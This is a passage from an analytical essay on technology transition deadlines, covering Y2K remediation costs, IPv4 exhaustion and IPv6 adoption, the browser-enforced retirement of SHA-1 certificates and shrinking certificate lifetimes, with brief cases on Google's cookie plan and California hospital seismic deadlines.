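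The usual estimate of what Y2K cost the United States is about $100 billion. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a Commerce Department study, put that at $365 per resident, with spending of around $30 billion a year at the peak. The federal government paid about $8.5 billion of the total. The Senate committee collected other US estimates, which ranged from $134 billion to $225 billion. Estimates for the world ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center thought private organizations had spent $200 billion. There was no agreed way of counting these costs. Some of the money also bought new computers that firms would have bought a few years later anyway, so the fault itself cost less than the total spent.

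### Did it need so much money?

Some experts questioned the alarm before the date. In *The Millennium Bug: Reasons not to Panic*, Anderson (1999) examined the systems of Cambridge University, whose 150 or so departments and colleges resemble a collection of small and medium-sized firms. He complained of plenty of noise and little hard data, because organizations that had spent fortunes would not share what they had found.

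The critics had a better argument afterwards, because countries that spent little also had few failures. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* named Russia, China and small African nations, and other critics pointed to South Korea. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005), the main academic criticism, concluded that most of the spending was "unproductive or, at least, misdirected". Quiggin's later post *Y2K* described the skeptics' preferred alternative, "fix on failure", which meant treating Y2K like any other bug and repairing programs as they broke, except in critical systems that depended on exact timing. The consulting firm Gartner had suggested that about 30 percent of failures would occur before 2000, so a quiet 1999 was already evidence that the fears were too great.

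Defenders of the work replied that the countries that had spent little had less to lose. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that developing countries depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it failed. The Senate committee added that multinational companies had repaired systems in the countries where they operated, that late countries had done a great deal in the last two months of 1999, and that many had kept extra staff on duty or switched to manual operation over the New Year.

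Late starters also paid less. In 1996, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and people expected the price to exceed $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Automated tools instead brought it down to a few pennies. A company with ten million lines would have paid $10 million to $20 million at the early price and perhaps half a million at the late one. Following the advice to start early was therefore expensive for anyone who could safely have waited. But the late starters used tools and test results that existed because others had started first, and the center thought most early starters depended too heavily on computers to risk waiting.

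The center's other evidence, an index of Y2K spending in 50 countries, is weaker than it looks. The center adjusted the index for the number of automated systems in each country and concluded that spending had been roughly in proportion to dependence on technology. But the index ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, and if spending had simply followed the number of systems, the adjustment should have removed most of that difference. The center explained the gap by saying that heavily computerized countries spent proportionately more, that some countries' costs were easier to see, and that late starters paid lower prices. These explanations are reasonable, but with such a large difference to explain, the index can't show that Sweden's spending was necessary.

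Comparing repaired and unrepaired systems within one country is more informative. Several failures on the Senate committee's list happened to people who had not installed an available update. The shops that charged customers twice had skipped a free upgrade to their card software, and a small trucking firm in Portland could not open its accounts because it had also missed an update. Most of the Medicare claims with impossible dates came from providers who had not upgraded. Leaving the fault alone did cause failures, but they were nuisances, and fixing them afterwards worked well enough.

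For small organizations, then, the skeptics were probably right. They were also right about embedded chips, which had prompted the most frightening predictions. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 percent of the chips to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested that only 0.001 percent would. Much of the money spent on checking chips went to confirming that they were fine, though nobody could have known this without some checking.

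Repairing large financial and government systems in advance was very likely worth the money, although nobody left such a system unrepaired to find out. Fix on failure works when faults turn up one at a time and somebody is free to repair them. A tax office with thousands of faulty programs that exchange data would have had many failures at once, with errors spreading from file to file and a year's worth of testing still to do. Overspending was probably worst among regulated companies, which Brown and Campbell expected to try to fix everything, partly because they could pass the cost on to customers.

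The Senate committee and the International Y2K Cooperation Center both judged that the effort had been justified, though both had spent the previous year or two urging people to make it.

### Two entries on the 1997 list

GAO publishes a "high-risk list" of government operations that are especially exposed to waste, fraud, mismanagement or failure. In February 1997 it added both Y2K and federal information security.

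Y2K came off the list once the date had passed, and the organizations that had managed it closed even sooner. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center planned to close the next day.

In May 1998 a presidential directive set a date for information security too, with the goal that within five years the United States would be able to protect critical infrastructure such as power, banking and telephones. The date was imposed, and few people were accountable for meeting it. In October 1999 GAO found that the group coordinating the work was far less visible than the Y2K council, and that the national plan the directive called for did not yet exist. Audits that year found significant security weaknesses in 22 of the largest agencies. In September 2000, nine months after the Y2K work had reached 99.9 percent completion, audits found such weaknesses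 in 24.

In a report that month, GAO urged the government not to lose the momentum of Y2K. It wanted agencies to keep their new inventories, testing methods and contingency plans. Above all, it wanted a federal chief information officer to succeed Koskinen and work full time on computing across the government. The budget office replied that Y2K had been much simpler than security because it was a finite problem with a fixed deadline, while security threats keep changing. The methods that had worked for Y2K might therefore not be the best for security. GAO agreed that Y2K was unique but insisted that security needed the same sustained leadership.

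Congress largely took GAO's advice. A 2002 act created an Office of Electronic Government inside the budget office, under an administrator appointed by the president, and GAO counts its proposal as substantially implemented. But security stayed on the list. Perhaps the new administrator's job was too broad, whereas Koskinen had only one problem to deal with. Still, the result fits the budget office's view better than GAO's.

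In 2023, the head of GAO told lawmakers that the government was still "not operating at a pace commensurate with the evolving threat" (FCW, *Cybersecurity still 'high risk' in GAO’s book after over 25 years*, 2023). GAO's most recent high-risk list, from February 2025, added one area to the previous 37 and removed none, so cybersecurity has now been on it for 28 years (GAO, 2025).

By May 2024, agencies had carried out 1,043 of the 1,610 cybersecurity recommendations GAO had made since 2010. But GAO keeps adding new ones, and Nick Marinos, one of its directors, calls the goal a moving target in GovCIO Media's *GAO’s Lessons for Closing the Federal Cyber Talent Gap*. In Y2K, by contrast, the list of faulty systems could only get shorter once managers had finished the inventory and the purchasing rule had stopped agencies from buying more of them.

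## Check that the date will force the work, which IPv4 exhaustion did not

By 1990 engineers could see that the internet would run out of addresses. They published IPv6, a complete replacement, in December 1998, more than twelve years before the central stock was empty. In 2012, with the stock gone, only about 0.5 percent of users had the new version. The date was certain to come, but it gave most people no reason to act because hardly anyone without the new version noticed a problem.

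### Why the two versions don't mix

Every message on the internet carries its sender's address and its recipient's. IPv4, in use since 1983, gives each address 32 binary digits, which allows 2³², or about 4.3 billion, addresses. IPv6 gives each address 128 digits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸, but it is no faster or more secure than IPv4. *The IPv6 transition* (2024), by Geoff Huston, chief scientist of the Asia-Pacific address registry APNIC, describes IPv6 as little more than IPv4 with bigger addresses.

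An IPv4 message has no room for a 128-bit IPv6 address, so a machine that has only IPv4 cannot answer one that has only IPv6. They need a translator between them, or one of them has to run both versions, which is called dual stack. A firm that adopts IPv6 early must therefore keep IPv4 for as long as any customer or supplier has only IPv4. The firm pays to run both and can reach almost nobody it couldn't reach before.

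Software makers, internet providers and websites each had reason to wait for the others to adopt IPv6. The makers of Windows, macOS and Linux eventually went first, but their IPv6 machines were on networks that carried only IPv4, so engineers devised automatic ways to wrap IPv6 messages inside IPv4 ones. One method failed for 20 to 30 percent of connections and another for about 40 percent, which damaged the reputation of IPv6 itself.

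### The days the addresses ran out

A central pool of IPv4 addresses supplied five regional registries, which supplied internet providers and other organizations. The central pool ran out at the start of 2011. The registries ran out over the next nine years, according to the yearly counts in *IP Addresses through 2025* (Huston, 2026).

| Region | Normal supply ended | Net new addresses that year | Net new addresses the year after |
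|---|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | April 2011 | 101.0 million | 0.6 million |
| Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia | 2012; last reserve gone in 2019 | 37.8 million | 1.0 million |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2014 | 18.7 million | 1.2 million |
| North America | 2015 | 2.3 million | −4.8 million |
| Africa | About the end of 2019 | 10.1 million | −0.2 million |

(The counts are net of addresses that moved between regions, so some are negative.)

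Nothing broke on any of these dates. Existing addresses kept working, so only people who wanted more were affected. They could still get some, because the registries held small reserves and rationed them. At the end of 2025 the registries had about 3.95 million addresses left to give out.

### How one address serves 64 customers

Providers that needed more addresses mostly shared the ones they had, using port numbers. Besides an address, each message carries a port number between 0 and 65,535 that tells a computer which of its connections the message belongs to.

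1. A customer's phone, which has a private address that works only inside the provider's network, asks for a web page.
2. A machine at the edge of that network replaces the private address with a public one, picks a free port number, say 20,417, and records which phone it has assigned it to.
3. The website sends the page to the public address, port 20,417.
4. The machine looks up 20,417 in its records and passes the page to the phone.

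Home routers have long let a household's devices share one public address. An internet provider does the same for whole neighborhoods, usually on top of the sharing at home. The lowest 1,024 port numbers are set aside for standard services, which leaves 64,512. If the provider reserves 1,000 for each customer, one public address serves 64 customers. The provider can serve more by lending port numbers only while customers are using them.

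A very large number of websites can also share one address, because a browser's opening message now includes the name of the requested site. Together, these methods let more than 30 billion devices use about 3 billion public addresses.

Sharing an address causes problems, some of them for other people. A device behind a shared address can open connections but can't easily receive them, which is awkward for games and home servers. The operators of a website that gets a flood of traffic from one address may block it without knowing whether the traffic comes from an attacker or from 64 households. Readers who replied to Huston's 2024 article complained of both problems.

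### What a used address costs

A provider can also buy or rent addresses from somebody who has spare ones. Huston tracks the sale price using one broker's records. An address cost just under $10 before 2016 and $20 to $25 around 2019. By the end of 2021 it cost $45 to $60, as buyers stocked up because they expected prices to keep rising. Amazon, the largest buyer, was probably securing years of supply for its cloud customers. Once the big buyers had what they wanted, the price fell, and it halved in 2025 alone. In the 40 days to 10 January 2026 the average was $22, and one block of 262,144 addresses sold for $9 each.

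At $22 an address, a provider that puts 64 customers behind each address has a one-time cost of about 34 cents per customer. At $60, it would have paid 94 cents. The equipment for sharing addresses costs extra, but a provider can install it without waiting for anyone else.

Each network that adopts IPv6 also makes it cheaper for the others to wait. Most applications use IPv6 whenever both ends have it, so a dual-stack network needs to buy fewer IPv4 addresses, which lowers their price for networks that have not moved. When firms on a shared network fix a common weakness, each repair can make the next one more worthwhile. Each move to IPv6 instead makes the next one less worthwhile, at least until so many networks have moved that a provider can drop IPv4 altogether. Huston expects the price of IPv4 addresses to collapse at that point.

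### Who has moved

On 28 March 2026, more than half of the people using Google's services reached them over IPv6 for the first time, at 50.10 percent, according to *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026). APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) puts the world figure at 42 percent, because APNIC weights each country by its number of internet users. IPv6's share of traffic can be lower still. It was only about 10 percent at a large exchange in Seattle, where networks hand traffic to one another, according to *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (Bush, 2026). Exchanges probably understate IPv6's share, though, because big video and web companies keep copies of their material inside providers' networks, and traffic from those copies never crosses an exchange.

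Ford's figures vary widely by country, from 73 percent in France, 72 in India and 65 in Saudi Arabia to 17 in Italy, 10 in Spain and 4 in Egypt.

If running out of IPv4 addresses had driven the move to IPv6, the regions that ran out first should be furthest ahead. The Internet Society's *IPv6 Capability Reaches 50% in the Asia Pacific Region* (2025) gives figures for a rough check. Asia-Pacific ran out first and was at 50 percent, and Africa ran out last and was at 4 percent, which fits. But Europe's region ran out second and had reached only 28 percent, while North America ran out fourth and led with 52 percent. Five regions are too few to settle the matter, and Africa may be behind for other reasons.

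India has 0.03 IPv4 addresses per person, against 4.67 in the United States, so a large new Indian operator had almost no IPv4 addresses to use. Reliance Jio built its mobile network around IPv6 because that was cheaper than building it around shared IPv4. Even if 64 customers shared each address, a company signing up 100 million customers would need about 1.6 million public addresses, plus enough equipment to track all their connections. Sending more traffic over IPv6 reduces the need for both. Older operators had already paid for IPv4 networks and wanted to get full value from them.

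New equipment also helped. Running both IPv4 and IPv6 was impractical on third-generation mobile networks, but fourth-generation ones could do it at no extra cost, and between 2012 and early 2018 the share of users with IPv6 rose from 0.5 to 17.4 percent. Running out of IPv4 addresses also contributed, since Huston says it got providers to take IPv6 seriously. TechSpot's *IPv6 reaches majority use in 21 countries* reports that in Tuvalu, a Pacific island nation, the share went from 0 to 59 percent within months of the arrival of Starlink, a satellite service that uses IPv6 by default. Scarcity can't explain adoption in France, which has 1.26 IPv4 addresses per person, nearly three times the world average. According to PING, APNIC's podcast, the successes in home broadband came where providers manage their customers' routers centrally. Such a provider can switch millions of homes to IPv6 without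 asking customers to do anything, which may partly explain France's adoption.

### The US government sets its own date

In November 2020 the White House budget office tried to force federal agencies to move to IPv6 by setting deadlines. Vought (2020), in *Completing the Transition to Internet Protocol Version 6 (IPv6)*, ordered them to run 20 percent of their networked equipment on IPv6 alone by the end of fiscal 2023, 50 percent a year later and 80 percent by 30 September 2025. According to the memo, some agencies had missed the 2012 and 2014 deadlines for earlier stages of the work.

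TIGTA's *The IRS Is Not Meeting Key Federal Requirements in Its Transition* (2024), an audit of the US tax agency, found that 28 of more than 200,000 devices were running on IPv6 alone at the end of fiscal 2023, when the target implied about 40,000. The agency had since taken 18 of the 28 offline because they could not communicate properly, and the other ten were in development or test environments. When the auditors urged the IRS to meet the 50 percent target, it refused. It also refused to take IPv4 off the systems that taxpayers use, because that would cut off anyone whose provider had not moved to IPv6. The memo did allow for keeping IPv4 at the public edge for a while. An IRS policy document describes a softer Treasury rule from November 2024, which requires only that new internet-facing systems run both versions.

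No official count for the whole government seems to exist. In HSToday's *If Not Now, When?*, Charles Sun, a former co-chair of the federal IPv6 task force, wrote that as of October 2025 no agency had announced reaching 80 percent. Sun took this as a strong sign that none had. Sun campaigns for IPv6, but an agency that had succeeded would probably have said so. Sun lists several causes, including a shortage of trained staff, incomplete vendor support and no consequences for missing the date. Other governments have had similar trouble. Jordi Palet writes in *Halfway there?* (2026) that many countries adopted IPv6 rules for government websites and then did not enforce them.

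### A failure, or good sense?

The migration to IPv6 failed by its designers' standards. They planned to give every machine IPv6 before the old addresses ran out, and then to switch IPv4 off. Huston (2025), in *What's going on with IPv6?*, recalls that in the early 1990s nobody imagined the migration would take more than five years. If IPv6 adoption keeps growing in a straight line at its pace since 2020, it will reach 100 percent in late 2045. That date is more a measure of the present pace than a forecast, because it assumes only that the coming years will resemble the last few.

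Huston attributes the delay to a change in how people use the internet, not to short-sightedness. Early designers wanted each device to have its own address so that any device could contact any other. Most people now use the internet to reach large companies' servers, which are usually nearby. The person's device always starts the connection, so it can use a borrowed address. The browser finds and checks the server by name, so the server's address hardly matters either. Huston asks why unique addresses for every device should be restored if the internet can work for thirty years without them.

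One reader answered that it is not working, because address sharing has pushed almost everything through a few giant companies and made it nearly impossible for anything except the web to work well. Huston shared some of the frustration but replied that nobody is in charge. The disagreement is largely about what the internet is for, since someone who wants to run a service from home has lost much more than someone who mainly watches videos.

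APNIC rejects the charge of systemic failure. It argues that providers sensibly used up their earlier investments while newcomers went straight to IPv6, and that a market without a central authority was always going to move unevenly. That is a fair account of why each provider acted as it did, but if IPv4 had been a security risk instead of short of addresses, the same sensible decisions would have left about half the world's users exposed fifteen years after the exhaustion date.

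### The test: who is cut off, and what is the cheapest way out?

Before relying on a date, a planner should ask who will be cut off that day and what their cheapest way to avoid it is. The date forces people to make the repair only if it costs them less than the cheapest workaround and less than doing nothing.

A provider with enough addresses could ignore the day the pool emptied at no cost. A newcomer needed addresses to do business, but could buy a few and share them for cents per customer. Adopting IPv6 did not spare it that expense, because its customers still wanted to reach sites that had only IPv4. In 2024 only 47 percent of the thousand most popular websites were reachable over IPv6. Adopting IPv6 was therefore the cheapest choice mainly for fast-growing operators like Jio, which did adopt it. In Y2K, by contrast, a faulty program would fail its own owner, and even the cheaper fixes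 usually required finding the program first.

The federal target was less likely to force the work. An agency that missed it lost nothing on 1 October 2025, and following it on public websites would have cut off some of the public.

If missing the date cuts nobody off, the planner can look for someone who can cut people off. Browser makers did this to websites with old certificates, but IPv6 had no obvious candidate. A website that refused IPv4 visitors today would turn away about half its audience, and one of Huston's readers guessed that Google or Amazon would want 95 to 99 percent of users on IPv6 before trying it.

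## Set a date and enforce it, as in the retirement of SHA-1

In February 2014, more than 98 percent of website certificates relied on SHA-1, a method that cryptographers had known to be weak for nine years. Three years later, browsers began to refuse SHA-1 certificates. Nobody had publicly forged one or knew when somebody would, so the deadline was imposed. It worked because a few browser makers could cut off any website that ignored it.

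### What a certificate does and how to forge one

A bank's customers need to know that the site in their browser belongs to the bank, so the site sends the browser a certificate, a file that links the site's name to the key for encrypting the connection. A company called a certificate authority, or issuer, signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the name. Every browser uses a list of issuers it trusts.

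The issuer runs the file through a hash function, a calculation that turns a message of any length into a short string called a hash, and signs the hash instead of the whole file. SHA-1, a US standard from 1995, produces hashes of 160 binary digits. As NIST explains, even a slight change to the message gives a very different hash, so a browser can repeat the calculation and see whether anyone has altered the certificate.

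There are more possible files than hashes, so some files must share one. Two files with the same hash are a collision, and the system is safe only while nobody can find one. Netcraft's *NIST continues using SHA-1 algorithm after banning it* (2014), by a company that surveys the web, describes how an attacker could use a collision:

1. Build two certificates with the same hash. One is an ordinary certificate for a site the attacker owns, and the other would make the attacker an issuer.
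2. Get a trusted issuer to sign the ordinary one.
3. Copy the signature onto the other certificate, where it is also valid because the hashes match.
4. Sign certificates for any website.

Researchers did this in 2008 with MD5, an older hash function. Issuers can make the attack harder by putting an unpredictable number near the start of each certificate, because the attacker has to know its exact contents in advance.

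A forger can impersonate a site that has already moved to a better hash function, as long as browsers still accept SHA-1 from anyone. *I Don't Accept the Risk of SHA-1* (2015) describes this as collective security, in which the lowest common denominator sets everyone's level of safety. This is the weakest-link problem described earlier, and a site owner who puts off the change bears little of the loss.

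### How the price of an attack fell

Finding a SHA-1 collision by trying messages until two have the same hash takes about 2⁸⁰ calculations. Lowering the exponent by one halves the work.

| Year | Advance | SHA-1 calculations | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | First attack faster than trying messages at random, on paper only | 2⁶⁹ | Out of reach |
| 2013 | Better attack, still on paper | 2⁶¹ | $700,000 in 2015, by a 2012 forecast |
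| 2015 | New estimate, using graphics chips | No new figure | $75,000 to $120,000 |
| 2017 | First actual collision | About 2⁶³ | 6,500 years of ordinary processor time and 100 years of graphics chip time |
| 2020 | First collision with two beginnings of the attacker's choice | About 2⁶³ | $45,000 |

The 2012 forecast came from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who expected the price of a collision to reach $173,000 by 2018 and thought criminals could afford that. Browser makers chose January 2017, a year earlier. But in October 2015 Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin reported in *Freestart collision for full SHA-1* that they had broken the function's inner calculation in about ten days on 64 graphics chips, using computing power that would have cost about $2,000 to rent. They estimated from this that a full collision would already cost less than Schneier's figure for 2018, so by the browser makers'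 own reasoning, January 2017 was too late.

In *The first collision for full SHA-1*, Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues (2017) then produced two PDF documents that looked different and had the same hash. This took about four times as many calculations as the theory predicted, partly because the prediction left out the inefficiency of graphics chips and of spreading the work over several data centers. The two files had to begin identically, which limits what a forger can do. In *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, Leurent and Peyrin (2020) removed that limit with 900 graphics chips and two months of computing. They paid $75,000 and estimated that a repeat would cost $45,000.

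The browsers' date was early enough for the web, but only narrowly. The 2017 collision became public on 23 February, less than eight weeks after that date, and the more dangerous kind of collision came three years later.

### Deadlines that nobody enforced

In 2006, a year after the first theoretical attack on SHA-1, NIST told federal agencies to stop using it for digital signatures as soon as practical, and to use its successors, the SHA-2 family, after 2010. In 2011, NIST extended the deadline to the end of 2013, according to Route Fifty's *Why so slow to move off SHA-1?* (2014).

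Agencies missed that date too. More than 92 percent of the certificates that issuers worldwide signed in the first weeks of 2014 used SHA-1, according to Netcraft. One, dated 23 January, was for NIST's own website, and NIST replaced it soon after Netcraft pointed this out. Browsers accepted all these certificates without warnings, so agencies lost nothing by being late, just as they had lost nothing by missing the federal IPv6 target.

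### Warnings that began two years early

In November 2013 Microsoft announced that issuers had to stop signing SHA-1 certificates by 1 January 2016 and that Windows would later stop accepting them. Entrust's *Google is sun setting SHA-1 in upcoming Chrome releases* (2014) describes this as three years' notice. A few months after the announcement, Netcraft predicted that Microsoft's plan, more than NIST's ban, would force issuers to change.

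Google (2014) then announced that Chrome would show warnings well before the cutoff. The warning a visitor saw depended on when the site's certificate would expire.

| SHA-1 certificate expires | Chrome 39, November 2014 | Chrome 40, after the holidays | Chrome 41, early 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to May 2016 | No warning | No warning | Lock with yellow triangle |
| June to December 2016 | No warning | Lock with yellow triangle | Lock with yellow triangle |
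| 2017 or later | Lock with yellow triangle | Blank page icon, as on an unencrypted site | Lock with red cross, address struck through |

This brought the consequences of a 2017 deadline forward to 2014. A site owner who bought a three-year SHA-1 certificate that autumn instead of a SHA-2 one would soon have to explain a warning to customers. Anyone who could not get SHA-2 yet could buy a one-year SHA-1 certificate and avoid the warnings for the time being.

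Site owners complained in the comments under Google's announcement. One, who looked after servers for other companies, had more than 40 to change at an hour or more each. Another pointed out that Google's own certificates still used SHA-1, which set off no warning because they expired every three months. The same person thought that warnings about certificates that were still safe would teach people to ignore warnings. But another reader said the purpose was to make the issuers act, and there was some sign of that. A customer of InCommon, an issuer that could not yet sign SHA-2 certificates, reported that it would start on 22 September, 17 days after Google's announcement. (It may have planned this already.)

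In October the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body where certificate issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, adopted the 2016 date for new certificates in *Ballot 118* (2014), with one issuer voting against. A week later, in reply to a question about 2017, the Google engineer Sleevi (2014) wrote in *Ballot 118* that SHA-1 signatures "will no longer be accepted" from 1 January of that year.

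| Date | What the survey covered | Share still using SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | All website certificates | Over 98 percent |
| May 2015 | All website certificates | Just under half |
| September 2015 | Certificate signatures | 28 percent |
| December 2015 | The 200,000 most popular sites | About 16 percent |
| Late 2016 | Websites, counted by Venafi | 35 percent |
| March 2017 | Websites, counted by Venafi | 21 percent |

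The December 2015 figure comes from the PKI Consortium (2016). ITPro's *35% of websites still rely on weak SHA-1 encryption* and Information Security Buzz's *Twenty-One Percent Of Websites Are Still Using Insecure SHA-1 Certificates* (2017) report the last two figures, which don't fit the earlier ones. Venafi sells certificate management software, so it had a reason to stress the problem, but it may also have counted many obscure sites that other surveys left out.

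The warnings seem to have affected which certificates people bought more than whether they replaced the ones they had. In February 2014 about 256,000 SHA-1 certificates were due to remain valid into 2017. Some 20 months later that number was about the same, according to Netcraft's *One million SSL certificates still using "insecure" SHA-1 algorithm* (2015), although Chrome was by then marking every one of them with a red cross. The accounting firm Deloitte had one that ran until 2020.

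### Who asked for more time

In October 2015, less than three months before issuers had to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates, the issuer Symantec proposed letting them continue through 2016. It wanted to help "a very small number of very large enterprise customers" that could not change in time. Microsoft, Entrust and the security company Trend Micro backed the proposal. Symantec withdrew it on 12 October, after the new estimate of the price of an attack on SHA-1 came out.

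The better argument for delay was that retiring SHA-1 could cut off people with old devices. *SHA-1 Deprecation*, by Matthew Prince, who runs the network company Cloudflare, reported tests on the company's traffic. About 1.69 percent of browsers, used by more than 37 million people, could not handle SHA-2. The share was 0.74 percent in the United States, but 6.08 percent in China and 5.39 percent in Cameroon. Many of those affected could not easily upgrade. When Mozilla moved its own site to SHA-2, downloads of its Firefox browser fell, because people with old browsers could no longer reach the page that offered a new one.

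Cloudflare and Facebook proposed a special certificate for organizations that could show they sent SHA-1 only to old browsers and SHA-2 to everyone else. Twitter supported the idea. But modern browsers would accept SHA-1 for another year, so during 2016 each extra SHA-1 certificate would have given a forger another chance to attack everybody. After that, the danger would have fallen mainly on people with old browsers, whose alternative was often no encryption at all. The forum did not adopt the proposal, which would have been much easier to defend a year later.

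Browser makers agreed to a few exceptions for card payments. Early in 2016 the payment company Worldpay said that thousands of shop terminals supported only SHA-1 and would stop working when Worldpay's certificates expired. After a discussion on a public mailing list, Mozilla let Symantec issue a handful of new SHA-1 certificates. Companies that asked for exceptions later that year had to publish the exact contents of the certificates beforehand, so that cryptographers could look for signs of a collision attack. Applicants had to admit in public that they were late, which probably kept the number of requests down.

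Some issuers quietly withdrew some of their old certificates from browsers' lists of trusted issuers, which put those certificates outside the forum's rules, and went on using them to sign SHA-1 certificates for old devices. Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues found Cloudflare still selling SHA-1 certificates in 2017. The practice did little harm to users of modern browsers, which no longer trusted the withdrawn issuer certificates.

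### Why the date held

An enforcement point is a party that can cut off those who have not made a change by refusing to connect with them. Browsers make good enforcement points because there are so few of them. *Towards Forward Secure Internet Traffic* (2019) notes that a few companies control the browsers, while servers have a vast number of owners. NIST could write rules for thousands of agencies' servers but could not make any browser reject servers that broke them.

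Microsoft, Google and Mozilla all planned to stop accepting SHA-1 certificates by 2017. If Chrome had acted alone, its users could have switched to a browser that still opened their favorite sites, as one angry commenter advised. When all the main browsers refuse the same certificates, the site owner has to deal with the complaints.

The previous chapter's test also gives the right answer for SHA-1. A site owner who missed the date stood to lose most visitors, and the easiest way to avoid this was to make the repair. SHA-2 had been a standard since 2002, some issuers let customers replace certificates themselves through a website, and more than 98 percent of browsers could read SHA-2 certificates. Early adopters of IPv6 have to keep the old system running for everyone who has not switched, but a site that moved early to SHA-2 had to do so only if many of its visitors used old devices.

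The cutoff also protected people visiting sites that hadn't replaced their SHA-1 certificates. If Venafi's count was right, a fifth of sites still had them in March 2017, but a forger could no longer use SHA-1 to deceive an up-to-date browser. An organizer with a strong enforcement point, such as the browser, therefore doesn't need every owner to finish the repair.

### Where SHA-1 survived

The change was much slower outside browsers. *Post Quantum Cryptography* (Campagna, LaMacchia and Ott, 2021) described the industry's move from SHA-1 to SHA-2 as still under way a decade after SHA-1 was officially deprecated. *On PQC Migration and Crypto-Agility* (Wiesmaier, Geißler and colleagues, 2021) attributed most of the delay to the time vendors and administrators took to update their products.

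*Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (2020) examines the retirement of SHA-1 in a field with no browsers to enforce it. OPC UA, a standard that industrial machines use to exchange data, deprecated its SHA-1-based security settings in 2017. Researchers scanned the internet weekly for seven months and collected 4,296 certificates from such machines. Half were SHA-1 certificates created after the deprecation. The researchers also saw operators renew 84 certificates. Only seven of the renewals replaced SHA-1, and one switched from SHA-2 to SHA-1. Since these operators were already changing certificates, choosing a better one would have taken almost no extra effort, but no machine rejected the old kind.

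Leurent and Peyrin listed other remaining uses of SHA-1 in 2020. About 17 percent of SSH servers, which accept remote logins, still used it to sign part of the exchange, and 18 percent of top-level domains, such as country codes, used it to sign entries in the internet's directory of names. The mail program in Windows 10 seemed to accept a SHA-1 certificate without a warning. Leurent and Peyrin argued that merely allowing SHA-1 is dangerous, because an attacker between two machines can make them use it instead of a stronger method.

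Even the web's certificate issuers took until 2026 to finish retiring SHA-1. They were still using it to sign their lists of canceled certificates, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Voting Period Begins*, although Sleevi had warned them in 2014 that browsers would reject lists signed this way. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC097* (2026) banned the remaining uses with no votes against. It also required issuers to cancel, before 15 September 2026, any unexpired intermediate certificates (the ones they use to sign other certificates) that contained SHA-1 (Zacharopoulos, *Revocation of SHA-1 subCAs*, 2026).

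NIST has set 31 December 2030 as the date by which the US government must stop using SHA-1, except where agencies need it to handle older information. This deadline is backed by stronger enforcement than those of 2010 and 2013. NIST says the government will not buy encryption products that still use SHA-1 after 2030, so vendors stand to lose sales. NIST has also told vendors to submit updated products early, because its testing program usually has a backlog before a deadline.

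### A new deadline every 47 days

Each certificate has an expiry date, after which browsers reject it. Limiting how long certificates can last therefore gives every website a recurring deadline.

The limit on certificate lifetimes was five years until 2015, according to Encryption Consulting, a company that sells certificate services. It then fell to about three years, and the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017) reduced it to 825 days. In 2020 Apple decided on its own that its Safari browser would trust new certificates for no more than 398 days. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020) then matched the forum's rules to the browsers', over the objections of four issuers. Issuers can vote in the forum, but a browser maker can impose a shorter limit without winning a vote there.

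The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which Apple proposed, set out the next reductions in the maximum certificate lifetime. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. By then, issuers will also have to repeat their check that an applicant controls the site's name before issuing a certificate if the last check is more than ten days old.

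The ballot gives several reasons for shortening the life of certificates. A certificate describes the facts on the day an issuer signed it, and those facts can go out of date, for example when somebody sells a domain name but keeps a valid certificate for it. Issuers can cancel a certificate, but browsers don't reliably find out. Shorter lives also make it faster to abandon a weak cryptographic method. After the forum voted to end SHA-1, some certificates still had years to run. With a 47-day limit, the last certificate using a weak method would expire within 47 days after issuers stop using that method, which should help with the much larger replacement of public-key cryptography.

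The schedule also makes replacing certificates by hand impractical. At an hour per server, the commenter with 40 servers would spend about 37 hours a year replacing 398-day certificates but about 310 hours replacing 47-day ones, and so would have to automate the work. The ballot treats automation as a byproduct, but it may be the most useful result, because an organization that can replace all its certificates automatically can also do so in an emergency. Issuers have long had to cancel certain faulty certificates within 24 hours, and the ballot acknowledges that many of their customers could not replace one that quickly.

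All four browser makers and 25 issuers voted for the schedule, and five issuers abstained. Davidson (2025), in *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days*, calls the debate "hotly contested". Opponents have reasonable objections. Some network equipment cannot replace its own certificate, so its owners must buy new equipment or do the work by hand every few weeks. A fault in the automation, or a long outage at an issuer, could take sites offline much sooner than before. Some of the issuers who voted yes also sell the automation that their customers will now need. The ballot spreads the reductions over three years, which leaves time to change course if something breaks.

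### Dates that slipped

Google had the same power over websites when it set a date for blocking third-party cookies, small files that let advertisers follow people from one site to another. It planned to block them in Chrome in the second half of 2024 and offered websites a set of replacement tools. *Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs* (2026) found that use of the tools rose after their introduction in 2023 but had peaked or stalled by the third quarter of 2024, when Google abandoned the plan. In late 2025 Google announced it would withdraw most of the tools too.

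The firms that had prepared for the date wasted their work, and according to the study, developers will probably be reluctant to adopt Google's future privacy proposals. Blocking these cookies would have hurt advertising, which funds many websites and much of Google, whereas refusing old certificates had done Google little harm.

California has been postponing its earthquake-safety deadlines for hospitals for much longer. After the Northridge earthquake of 1994, the state law SB 1953 gave hospitals until 2008 to strengthen or replace the buildings most likely to collapse, or stop using them for acute care. Lawmakers then let many hospitals wait until 2013, some until 2020 and a few even longer. By a second deadline, in 2030, hospital buildings must be able to keep working after an earthquake. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have let hospitals in general apply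 for a delay, but signed one that lets small, rural and financially weak hospitals ask for up to three more years, to 2033 at the latest.

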